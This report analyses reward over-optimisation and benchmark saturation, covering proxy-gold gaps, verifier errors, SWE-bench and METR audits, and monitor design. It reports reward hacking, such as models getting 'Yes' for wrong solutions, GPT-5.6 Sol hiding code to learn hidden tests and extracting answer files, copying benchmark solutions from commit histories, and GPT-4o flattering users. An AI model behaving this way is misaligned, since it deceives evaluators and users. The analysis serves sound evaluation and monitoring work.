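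Gao and colleagues relate the constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to Manheim and Garrabrant's variants of Goodhart's law. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$, with a slope steeper than $\alpha$. They attribute this difference to regressional error, which makes the score overstate a real improvement. The $\beta$ term has no counterpart in the normal model of best-of-n, where quality never falls. They attribute it mainly to the extremal variant, in which outputs become unlike those the proxy was trained on. The fits alone can't confirm either explanation, but they do show that the gap between proxy and gold starts to open immediately, so a widening gap is not evidence that quality has begun to fall.

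Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models had a smaller $\beta$. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

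A gold model supplies unlimited labels without random error, so the experiment could follow the whole curve. But the experiment can't show whether people would have agreed with those labels. The gold model learned from human ratings of ordinary outputs, which differ from heavily optimised ones. If the gold and proxy models both score long answers too highly, both scores can rise while quality falls. If the gold model scores unfamiliar answers too low, its scores can fall when human ratings would not.

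### Replications

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It also examined how the peak depends on $M$, the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, which ranged from 600 to 300,000. In theory, the best attainable gain grows like $\sqrt{\log M}$, and the KL at which it occurs grows like $\log M$. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, the 500-fold increase in data across this range only about doubles that KL.

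The data clearly favour slow growth of this kind over growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$, but the exact form is less clear. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. For the two larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit significantly better when the labels contained no noise. The researchers located each peak using the gold reward, which a developer would not have. They also selected or reweighted existing answers, and left policy training and human preferences for future work.

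Other replications changed the training method but still used a model as the standard for true reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated human preferences with a 7-billion-parameter reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the standard, and Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve.

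Tasks with checkable answers provide a firmer measure of true reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward came from a language model's answers to questions about each solution. Accuracy improved and then levelled off. The researchers deliberately kept training well past that point, and accuracy eventually dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The model being trained had found ways to get a "Yes" for incorrect solutions.

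*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book, describes an agent whose reward for good-looking behaviour reached about 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The text dates this split to step 1302, but the table already shows it at step 1000. Doubling the maximum output length at step 1416 did not stop the collapse, which suggests that cut-off answers were not the main cause.

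*Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubric scores and tested them on questions outside the training data. On a set of hard medical questions, proxy and gold scores rose together until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72% and the gap between the two had grown from 29 to 44 points. On the training questions, the reward averaged 98% over steps 400 to 600, which left it almost no room to rise.

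### Rewarding agreement

Some researchers train models without an answer key. They sample many answers to a question, treat the most common one as correct, and reward every answer that matches it. The reward reaches its maximum when all the model's answers agree.

*From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The share of answers that agreed with the majority quickly reached its upper limit, and accuracy levelled off afterwards, at around step 125. When the researchers used the true answers as the reward, agreement rose more slowly. Reaching the limit would matter because once all the answers to a question get the same reward, the reward can't favour the better ones.

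In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B gave 0 as its final answer to two unrelated science problems at training step 846, even though its working contained the correct results. It received the full reward both times because all its sampled answers agreed.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) defines two ways to compare such a reward with the true reward. One is the difference between their averages. The other is the share of answers that get the same reward from both, which can be misleading. Suppose a model gives ten wrong answers to a question, four of them identical. Those four are wrongly rewarded, but the other six correctly get nothing, so the two rewards agree on 60% of the answers. If all ten then become identical, agreement drops to zero, even though the model's accuracy was already zero.

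*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when majority votes can replace checked answers in training, and considers whether the errors across a batch of outputs share a common component. Wrong votes don't always ruin training, because errors that push the model in unrelated directions should largely cancel, but a shared error accumulates.

Checked answers can fail as well if the checker makes mistakes. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) divides the accepted answers into correct ones and hacks, which are wrong answers that get through. Write $p$ for the share of all answers that the checker accepts and $q$ for the share of those that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. It falls while the reward rises if

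$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p>0,$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. If acceptance rises from 60% to 70% while the hacked share rises from 10% to 30%, correct answers fall from 54% to 49%. The acceptance rate alone would look like steady progress.

### A legal model that stopped giving answers

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on a proxy reward that ignored correctness. They used Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and 16 kinds of yes-or-no question from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The reward was a weighted sum of three features: the number of citations (weight 1.0), the number of legal jargon terms (0.7) and the length in words (0.3). They measured each feature in standard deviations from the original model's average and capped it at three in either direction.

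The training method, GRPO, has the model write eight responses to each question and favours those that score above the group's average. Sahoo and Shenk also logged a true reward, which did not affect training. It was +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 if the response contained no readable answer.

Over the 476 training steps, the smoothed proxy score rose from about −0.5 to +1.7. The table compares the model's results on 320 new questions before and after training. The signed true reward in the last row can be calculated from the rows above it.

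| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per response | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Jargon terms per response | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per response | 107 | 193 |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 0.900 | 0.109 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 0.500 | 0.072 |
| Accuracy when the model answered | 0.556 | 0.657 |
| Average signed true reward | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The missing answers account for the whole drop in accuracy. When the model did answer, it was right slightly more often than before, but this is based on only about 35 answers. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among the answers given fell from 54.2% to 20.0%, but the lower figure is just one correct answer out of five. Neither result shows whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

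Much of the collapse may come from a length limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens and was instructed to put its answer at the end, but the proxy reward kept rising with length up to about 308 words, which would not fit within the limit. The average response grew from 136 tokens at step 5 to about 250 in the second half of training, so many responses were probably cut off before the answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't distinguish this from a learned tendency not to commit to an answer. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help to distinguish them.

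They also offer a proof that never answering is the best strategy under such a proxy. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, jargon and length with or without an answer. On that assumption, a long response scores the same whether or not it ends with an answer, so the proxy gives the model no reason to answer or to stop answering. In this experiment, the token limit may have given it a reason to stop answering.

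The true reward scores missing answers as zero, which hides most of the failure. Accuracy fell by 43 points, but the average signed reward fell only from 0.10 to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1, a change that would look almost flat on a monitor showing only that average. At the start, wrong answers cancelled most of the correct ones, and at the end nearly every response scored zero.

### The rolling correlation and the Regret Gap

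Sahoo and Shenk tested two measures that are meant to detect such a failure during training. The *rolling correlation* is Pearson's coefficient between the proxy score and the true reward over the most recent 128 responses:

$$\rho_t=\operatorname{corr}\big(\text{proxy scores},\ \text{true rewards}\big)\ \text{over the window ending at }t.$$

They expect the value to be near 1 for a healthy reward and to drift towards zero or below for a failing one. In their run, the value stayed near zero, often dipped below it, and ended at −0.020.

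An alarm for a falling correlation would probably never have gone off, because they report no period when the correlation was high. There was little reason to expect such a period, since before training a separate style score that depended almost entirely on length already had a slight negative relation to correctness, and the model rarely cited anything. The run therefore shows the effect of optimising a score that was never informative, rather than a good proxy losing its validity.

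The expected value of 1 is also unrealistic. In Landesberg's audit, even the best of the five judges had a within-prompt correlation of only 0.70. A window of 128 responses is also so small that, if the true correlation is zero, chance alone will often produce values as far out as ±0.17, and probably further, because the window contains groups of eight responses to the same question. If only 11% of responses contain an answer, as in the final test, about 14 responses in a window have a nonzero true reward, and the coefficient depends almost entirely on them.

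The *Regret Gap* compares how much the averages have changed since the start:

$$RG_t=\big[\bar r_p(t)-\bar r_p(0)\big]-\alpha\,\big[\bar r_t(t)-\bar r_t(0)\big].$$

Here $\bar r_p$ and $\bar r_t$ are the smoothed proxy score and true reward. The constant $\alpha$ (unrelated to Gao and colleagues' $\alpha$) converts true reward into proxy units. It is the slope of a line fitted to the first 10% of training, which assumes the two rewards move together during that time. A gap of zero means the true reward has risen enough to match the proxy. In this run the gap climbed unevenly to almost 2 and ended at 1.097.

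The assumption about the first 10% of training looks wrong here. Accuracy on the 84 held-out questions fell from 0.500 at step 15 to 0.440 at step 30 and 0.333 at step 45, all within that period. If the proxy rises while the true reward falls during the warm-up, the fitted slope is negative. Any further loss of true reward then makes the Regret Gap smaller, as if the loss had been expected.

The slope is also unstable when the true reward barely changes, because the calculation divides by the true reward's variance. The proxy rose by about 2.2 over the run, so a final gap of 1.097 means the formula attributed roughly half of that rise to the true reward, even though the true reward stayed almost flat. The final gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the improvement was false. The gap's upward trend is more informative, but here it adds little to the proxy and accuracy curves.

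The style score failed in another way. On a scale of 0 to 1, it varied between 0.44 and 0.99 before training, but afterwards nearly all responses scored close to 0.99. The proxy rewarded the same feature that the style score measured, so training pushed this diagnostic score to its ceiling too.

### Training, selection and prompts

Wahi compares three ways to optimise against a score: training a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. The comparison uses the *signed proxy gap*, which is the average proxy score minus the average true reward:

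$$g(\pi)=\hat J(\pi)-J(\pi).$$

Subtracting the starting model's gap between proxy and true reward from the trained model's gap shows how much the optimisation has added. Both rewards must be on the same scale, because otherwise changing the units of one would change the gap. The gap would be meaningless for Sahoo and Shenk's run, where the proxy is measured in standard deviations and the true reward is a count of answers.

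The paper has no new experiments with language models. Its results come from an exact calculation with five possible outputs.

| Output | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 30% | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| True reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Proxy A | 0 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Proxy B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

Proxy A is accurate for common outputs but overrates two rare ones. Proxy B overrates the most common output, which is worthless. Over the starting distribution, proxy A's correlation with the true reward is 0.93 and proxy B's is −0.43. Someone who checked these correlations before optimisation would reject B and approve A.

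With proxy A, the average true reward starts at 0.31. Selection raises it to 0.68, but with enough draws selection always picks output e and the average falls to 0.10. Under the stand-in for training, the true reward rises to 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. Under the stand-in for prompt revision, which can shift the probabilities in only one restricted way, the true reward ends at 0.60. That restriction does not prevent a fall with proxy B, where prompt revision lowers the true reward to 0.04. The signed gap for B is already 0.44 before any optimisation.

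So none of the three methods is safest in general. A single counterexample is enough to show this, however unrealistic the stand-ins are, but the sizes of the effects don't carry over to real models. Wahi also cites a production case in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0%, mainly by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

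### Why the measures can disagree

The same five outputs show that the correlations and the gap can behave differently. The simulated training multiplies each output's probability by $e^{\lambda\hat R}$, where $\hat R$ is the proxy score and $\lambda$ is the optimisation pressure, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. This is the distribution that training with a KL penalty would ideally produce. The table shows the results for proxy A at four levels of pressure.

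| Pressure $\lambda$ | Average proxy | Average true reward | Signed gap | Correlation across current outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 | −0.01 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.53 | −0.99 |

At $\lambda=6$, the true reward is almost exactly at its peak. The averages at the first three levels have a correlation over time of 0.99, which would suggest that the proxy was working perfectly, but the correlation across the outputs the model now produces is nearly zero. At $\lambda=20$, with quality well past its peak, the correlation over time is still 0.45 because it includes the early improvement.

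The correlation reaches zero at the peak for a mathematical reason. Along this path,

$$\frac{d\,J}{d\lambda}=\operatorname{Cov}(\hat R,R),\qquad \frac{d\,\hat J}{d\lambda}=\operatorname{Var}(\hat R),$$

with the covariance and the variance taken over the model's current outputs. The true reward rises as long as the covariance is positive, and falls once it is negative. The gap widens whenever the covariance is smaller than the proxy's variance, which can easily happen while quality is still improving. When there are many prompts, the covariance in question is the one within prompts, averaged over all of them. A correlation across prompts doesn't tell us which way training will move the true reward.

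A within-prompt correlation near zero can therefore be interpreted without an earlier baseline. It means that optimizing the proxy has stopped improving the target, or never improved it. Sahoo and Shenk's rolling correlation is only a rough substitute because it mixes different prompts, but its near-zero values are consistent with a signed true reward that hardly changed.

Real training follows this path only approximately, because an update can change something shared by all the answers to a prompt. Suppose four answers have proxy scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and each answer's true reward equals its proxy score. After training, four new answers have proxy scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6 but true rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The within-prompt correlation is 1 both times, so only the averages reveal the failure: the proxy average has risen by 2 while the true average has fallen by 1. Monitoring therefore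 requires both the within-prompt correlation and the averages, which can use the same reference labels.

### Which sign came first

The order of events varies between the experiments, partly because they recorded different things.

| Experiment | What moved first | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | The proxy-gold gap opened from the start, before the gold reward peaked | Whether the correlation across outputs weakened before the peak, since the curves show averages |
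| *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* | Accuracy levelled off while the reward kept rising, then collapsed | Whether the link between reward and correctness weakened before accuracy levelled off |
| *Rubric Dropout* | The gap was already 29 points when the gold score peaked | Whether the training reward had flattened by then, since the 98% is an average over later steps |
| *From the Inside Out* | Agreement reached its ceiling, then accuracy stalled | Whether the ceiling caused the stall |
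| Sahoo and Shenk | Accuracy fell within the first 45 steps | Whether a correlation that started high would have given a warning |
| Wahi's five outputs, proxy A | The correlation weakened while the gap was still close to zero | Whether real training runs behave the same way |

The best evidence that a weakening correlation can precede a fall in quality therefore comes from a calculation rather than a training run. Sahoo and Shenk tracked a correlation throughout training, but it started too low to weaken. A direct test would start with a proxy that has a clearly positive within-prompt correlation with the true reward, and measure that correlation on fresh outputs at each checkpoint until well after the true reward peaks.

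Saturation preceded the stall in the majority-vote run, but the other failures began without it. In *Rubric Dropout*, the proxy score on the medical test questions was only about 60% when the gold score started to fall. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy on the held-out questions had dropped by 17 points before the proxy had completed a fifth of its eventual rise. Anyone waiting for the proxy score to level off would have noticed both failures too late.

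## Case reports of evaluations that lost their use

In practice, developers rarely have a true reward to plot beside the proxy score. They usually notice a problem because the score stalls, rises implausibly fast or conflicts with users' experience of the system, and then have to work out the cause.

### SWE-bench Verified and its faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can repair real software. Each of its 500 tasks gives the model an issue (a bug report or feature request) from one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the fix. The model changes the code and solves the task if its change passes hidden tests. OpenAI compiled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 older tasks. Three engineers reviewed each of the older tasks to remove faulty tests.

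OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that progress had slowed well below the maximum score, with the best result rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were the cause, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts.

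They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. For example, one set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses any other name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

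These faults affect 82 tasks (59.4% of 138), or 16.4% of the benchmark. If correct solutions always fail those tasks and can pass all the others, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%. The best model scored 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, but only 13 or 14 of them were solvable under this assumption. Scores that seemed to have stagnated were therefore close to the maximum possible.

The ceiling is not a strict limit, however, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter, `edit_only`, that isn't specified in the issue, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. This doesn't prove that the rise came from memory, because OpenAI doesn't report how many of those tasks the earlier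 top-scoring models solved.

OpenAI also used GPT-5 to test whether three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had memorized details of each task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them in its prompts, OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases. OpenAI published examples but not the number of affected tasks, so the published evidence does not fully support its claim that higher scores increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

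### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, which is a good way to find tests that reject correct solutions. To find tests that accept bad solutions, someone has to read the ones that passed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for part of the same benchmark (METR, 2026). It recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the 12 projects. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests.

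The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted, and approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

The 68% baseline has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR's intervals don't include, but this uncertainty doesn't overturn the main result. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, the adjusted and unadjusted gaps imply that the average score was about 58% by the tests and 23% by the maintainers. If the true baseline were 54%, two standard errors lower, the adjusted gap would still be about 16 points.

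A widening gap between test scores and maintainers' approval would suggest that the scores are becoming less correlated with usable code, whereas a steady gap would mean only that they are too high. METR found that test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than approval, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was only 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and in one project the gap narrowed. The evidence that the proxy was weakening is therefore thin. METR did find some progress that the tests can't measure, since the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

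Unlike human contributors, the models had only one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't claim they were incapable of writing acceptable code. All five models are also at least a year old.

One of METR's results seems to contradict OpenAI's audit. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found an acceptable patch for only one issue. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%. The two organisations also counted different things. OpenAI counted tasks whose tests could reject a correct solution, but a model can still fail such a task because its solution is wrong. And maintainers may reject working code for its style, so METR's count would miss some correct solutions that the tests had rejected.

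### SWE-bench Pro and a score above the ceiling

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presents the replacement benchmark as harder, more varied and more resistant to contamination. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Someone watching only for a plateau or a cluster of scores at the top would have seen no reason to worry.

OpenAI audited the benchmark and published the results in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks were broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers independently reviewed each flagged task and marked 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its February recommendation.

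Subtracting the broken tasks from 100% gives a ceiling near 70%, which can't be right because a model had already scored ten points higher. Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. For 9.4% of the benchmark, the problem the engineers named most often was tests that check too little, which an incomplete fix can pass. If the other broken tasks all block correct solutions, the ceiling is 75.3%, and the best score is still five points, or about 37 tasks, above it.

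Models may score above the estimated ceiling because the engineers judged some tasks too harshly, or because the models guessed unstated requirements or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes. A score above the ceiling is therefore also a warning sign, but only a team that has already examined the tasks can use it.

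The tasks in both benchmarks came from the history of software projects, where developers had written each set of tests to check one particular change. The newer benchmark was made the same way and had the same faults. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks specifically for testing models.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected set of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. QbitAI (September 2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has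 fallen!* that the model then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

The order of events makes this case easier to interpret than SWE-bench Verified. Epoch corrected the problems before the scores reached the top, so a score near 100% is good evidence that the model can solve nearly all of them. If the errors had remained, the best scores might have levelled off lower down, as they did on SWE-bench Verified. (The 42% covers all tiers, so it doesn't give the old ceiling of Tier 4.)

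The tier was of little further use for comparing models. Each problem is worth about 2.3 points, and a better successor to Astra could solve at most one more. Even if one model solves everything a rival solves and three more problems, that is weak evidence that it is better, because when two equally good models differ on three problems, the same model will solve all three a quarter of the time.

### Time horizons with too few long tasks

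METR's best-known measure has no maximum score but can still run out of useful tasks. Skilled people attempt a set of mostly software tasks, and their completion times serve as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits the logistic curve of item response theory to a model's results, with the logarithm of that time as the difficulty:

$$P(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(\log_2 t-\log_2 h)}}$$

Here $P(t)$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ is the discrimination. The *50% time horizon* $h$ is the task length at which this chance is one half. It measures how difficult a task the model can do, not how long the model can work.

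To estimate $h$, METR needs tasks of about that length, including some that the model fails. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. But The Decoder reports that only five take 16 hours or more. If a horizon depended on those five alone and $\beta$ were 0.6, solving three of them instead of two would make it about 2.5 times as long. The other 223 tasks make the estimate more stable, but only because the fit assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there is almost no data.

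METR (2026) warned in March, before the strongest models arrived, that results were becoming more sensitive to analysis choices as the task set saturated. Correcting one mistake in the curve fitting had just lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and included a notice in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

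A second failure made the first one worse in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. Sol's horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts.

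| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At METR's earlier pace of one doubling every four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

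Each of the three rules for scoring cheating has a flaw. A model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure can make the horizon too short. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the informative long tasks. Any undetected cheating also counts as success in all three figures. METR had only five tasks of 16 hours or more, so it could not discard the doubtful runs and still have a usable estimate, as it could have with hundreds. It described none of the figures as robust.

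METR nevertheless concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. That was probably the best evidence available, but relying on the trend assumes that the new model follows it, which a measurement is supposed to check.

METR released a new version in November. The title of its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), continues "and are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an account from MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of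 which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The new tasks give scores some room to rise again. However, METR estimated how long the longest tasks would take people, so their difficulty is less certain, and open-ended work needs the kind of expert judgement that automated scoring was meant to avoid.

Some critics doubt that the horizon reflects real work at all. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real tasks, and that the gap is growing. METR itself describes its tasks as cleaner than most paid work. The claim of a growing gap is harder to assess because Naam compares the companies' data with extrapolations of METR's chart rather than with measurements of the same models.

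### Safety tests that models pass completely

Saturation matters most when a developer wants to show that a model is not dangerous. A low score on a test of hacking skill can support that claim if any model able to do serious damage would score higher. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything the test requires, but not how much more it can do.

ASCII reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of cyber capability. In August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out that the model had "Critical" cyber capability, the level at which its safety rules are strictest (Reuters, August 2026, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). It later classified the model at that level and restricted requests that could lead to advanced attacks. Developers can still take precautions as if a model has a capability when a test can no longer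 rule it out.

For the system card of Claude Opus 5.5, the document in which Anthropic reports the model's safety testing, METR (2026) assessed whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at the company. Instead of the 228 time-horizon tasks, METR used five difficult ones over ten business days. One is a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. It has no maximum score, because someone can always try for a faster time. Another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. These tasks leave more room to measure strong models, but five are too few for a precise estimate, and METR called its evaluation preliminary.

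### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was *sycophantic*. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI did not publish an experiment removing the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much the ratings reward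 contributed.

The automated evaluations generally looked good before release, as did a small user trial. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the positive results. The rollout finished on a Friday. By Sunday, early use had made the sycophancy clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday.

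The user trial was a weak check on this change because it measured thumbs-up ratings, along with usage and preferences between answers, and the training reward also came from thumbs-up ratings. If people tend to approve of flattery, it raises both the reward and the trial results, so the two agree while quality falls. The same kind of shared error can make a judge's verdicts match faulty reference labels. The testers' impressions were the only evidence from a different source. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the metrics look good.

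Other scores are faulty from the start. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a short-lived recall score for code search. *Recall* is the share of the relevant files that a search returns, so a tool that returns the whole repository always scores 100%. If 5 files in a repository of 10,000 are relevant, only 0.05% of what that tool returns is useful. Scoring such a tool would reveal the flaw at once, whereas the sycophancy problem took users to discover.

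### Limits of case reports

Most of these accounts come from organisations with a stake in them. OpenAI competes on the coding benchmarks it audited, although it also withdrew its own advice and published evidence that its own model had remembered answers. METR is more independent, but it depends on developers for access. OpenAI had to approve the report on GPT-5.6 Sol and could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. Anthropic could edit the summary for Opus 5.5. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it, so outsiders can't properly check the conclusions.

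In hindsight, the testers' unease about GPT-4o looks like a clear warning, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in twenty is bad, and testers doubt every bad update and about three in ten good ones. Then only about 15% of the updates they doubt are bad. Their doubts would still justify a closer look, but blocking every update they doubted would stop many good ones.

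The cases also do not show how common such failures are. OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified because its scores had stalled, and GPT-4o's flattery was obvious to ordinary users within a weekend. Nobody has a reason to investigate an evaluation with unremarkable scores and a less visible fault, and nobody has counted such evaluations.

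## Designing a monitor: samples, alarm rules and diagnosis

A monitor runs the same checks at every release, even when nothing looks wrong. The table lists the parts of a monitor for a language-model judge and what each part is based on.

| Part | What it needs | What it can reveal | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling statistics | Scores only | The judge no longer separates good answers from better ones | Standard calculations, but the usual alarm thresholds are conventions |
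| Scoring old answers again | Answers that experts have already marked | The judge has changed | Experiments with real changes of judge |
| Correlation on new answers | New expert marks | The judge no longer ranks answers as the experts do | Statistical theory for the sample sizes, practitioners' judgement for the protocol |
| Transport test | New expert marks | The scores are too high or too low for a new system | One main benchmark, with a model's labels |
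| Diagnostic order | Results of the other checks | The likeliest cause of an alarm | Practitioners' judgement |

### Ceiling statistics

The fictional company can calculate most ceiling statistics from the judge's scores alone, but it needs to calculate them separately for clarity, accuracy and tone. Suppose that for clarity the judge gave the first release 24 fives, 17 fours and 9 threes, the second 38 fives, 10 fours and 2 threes, and the third 46 fives and 4 fours.

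| Clarity | First release | Second release | Third release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with the top score | 48% | 76% | 92% |
| Share of pairs of answers with equal scores | 37% | 61% | 85% |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Headroom below 5 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

If the company uses the judge to choose among drafts, it should count ties between drafts of the same answer instead.

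Another useful number is the gap between the two best systems divided by its paired standard error. Write $d$ for the difference between their scores on one question, $\bar d$ for its average over $n$ questions and $s_d$ for its standard deviation. The ratio is

$$\frac{\bar d}{s_d/\sqrt n}.$$

Unlike the saturation index, this ratio uses the results on each question. Suppose the third release gains a point on 12 questions and loses a point on 2. The gap is 0.20, its standard error is 0.07, and the ratio is 2.9, so the improvement is probably real.

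The ratio becomes unreliable when few questions change. A perfect fourth release would gain a point on four questions and lose none. The ratio would be 2.1, which looks significant, but if the two releases were equally good, all four changes would still go the same way one time in eight.

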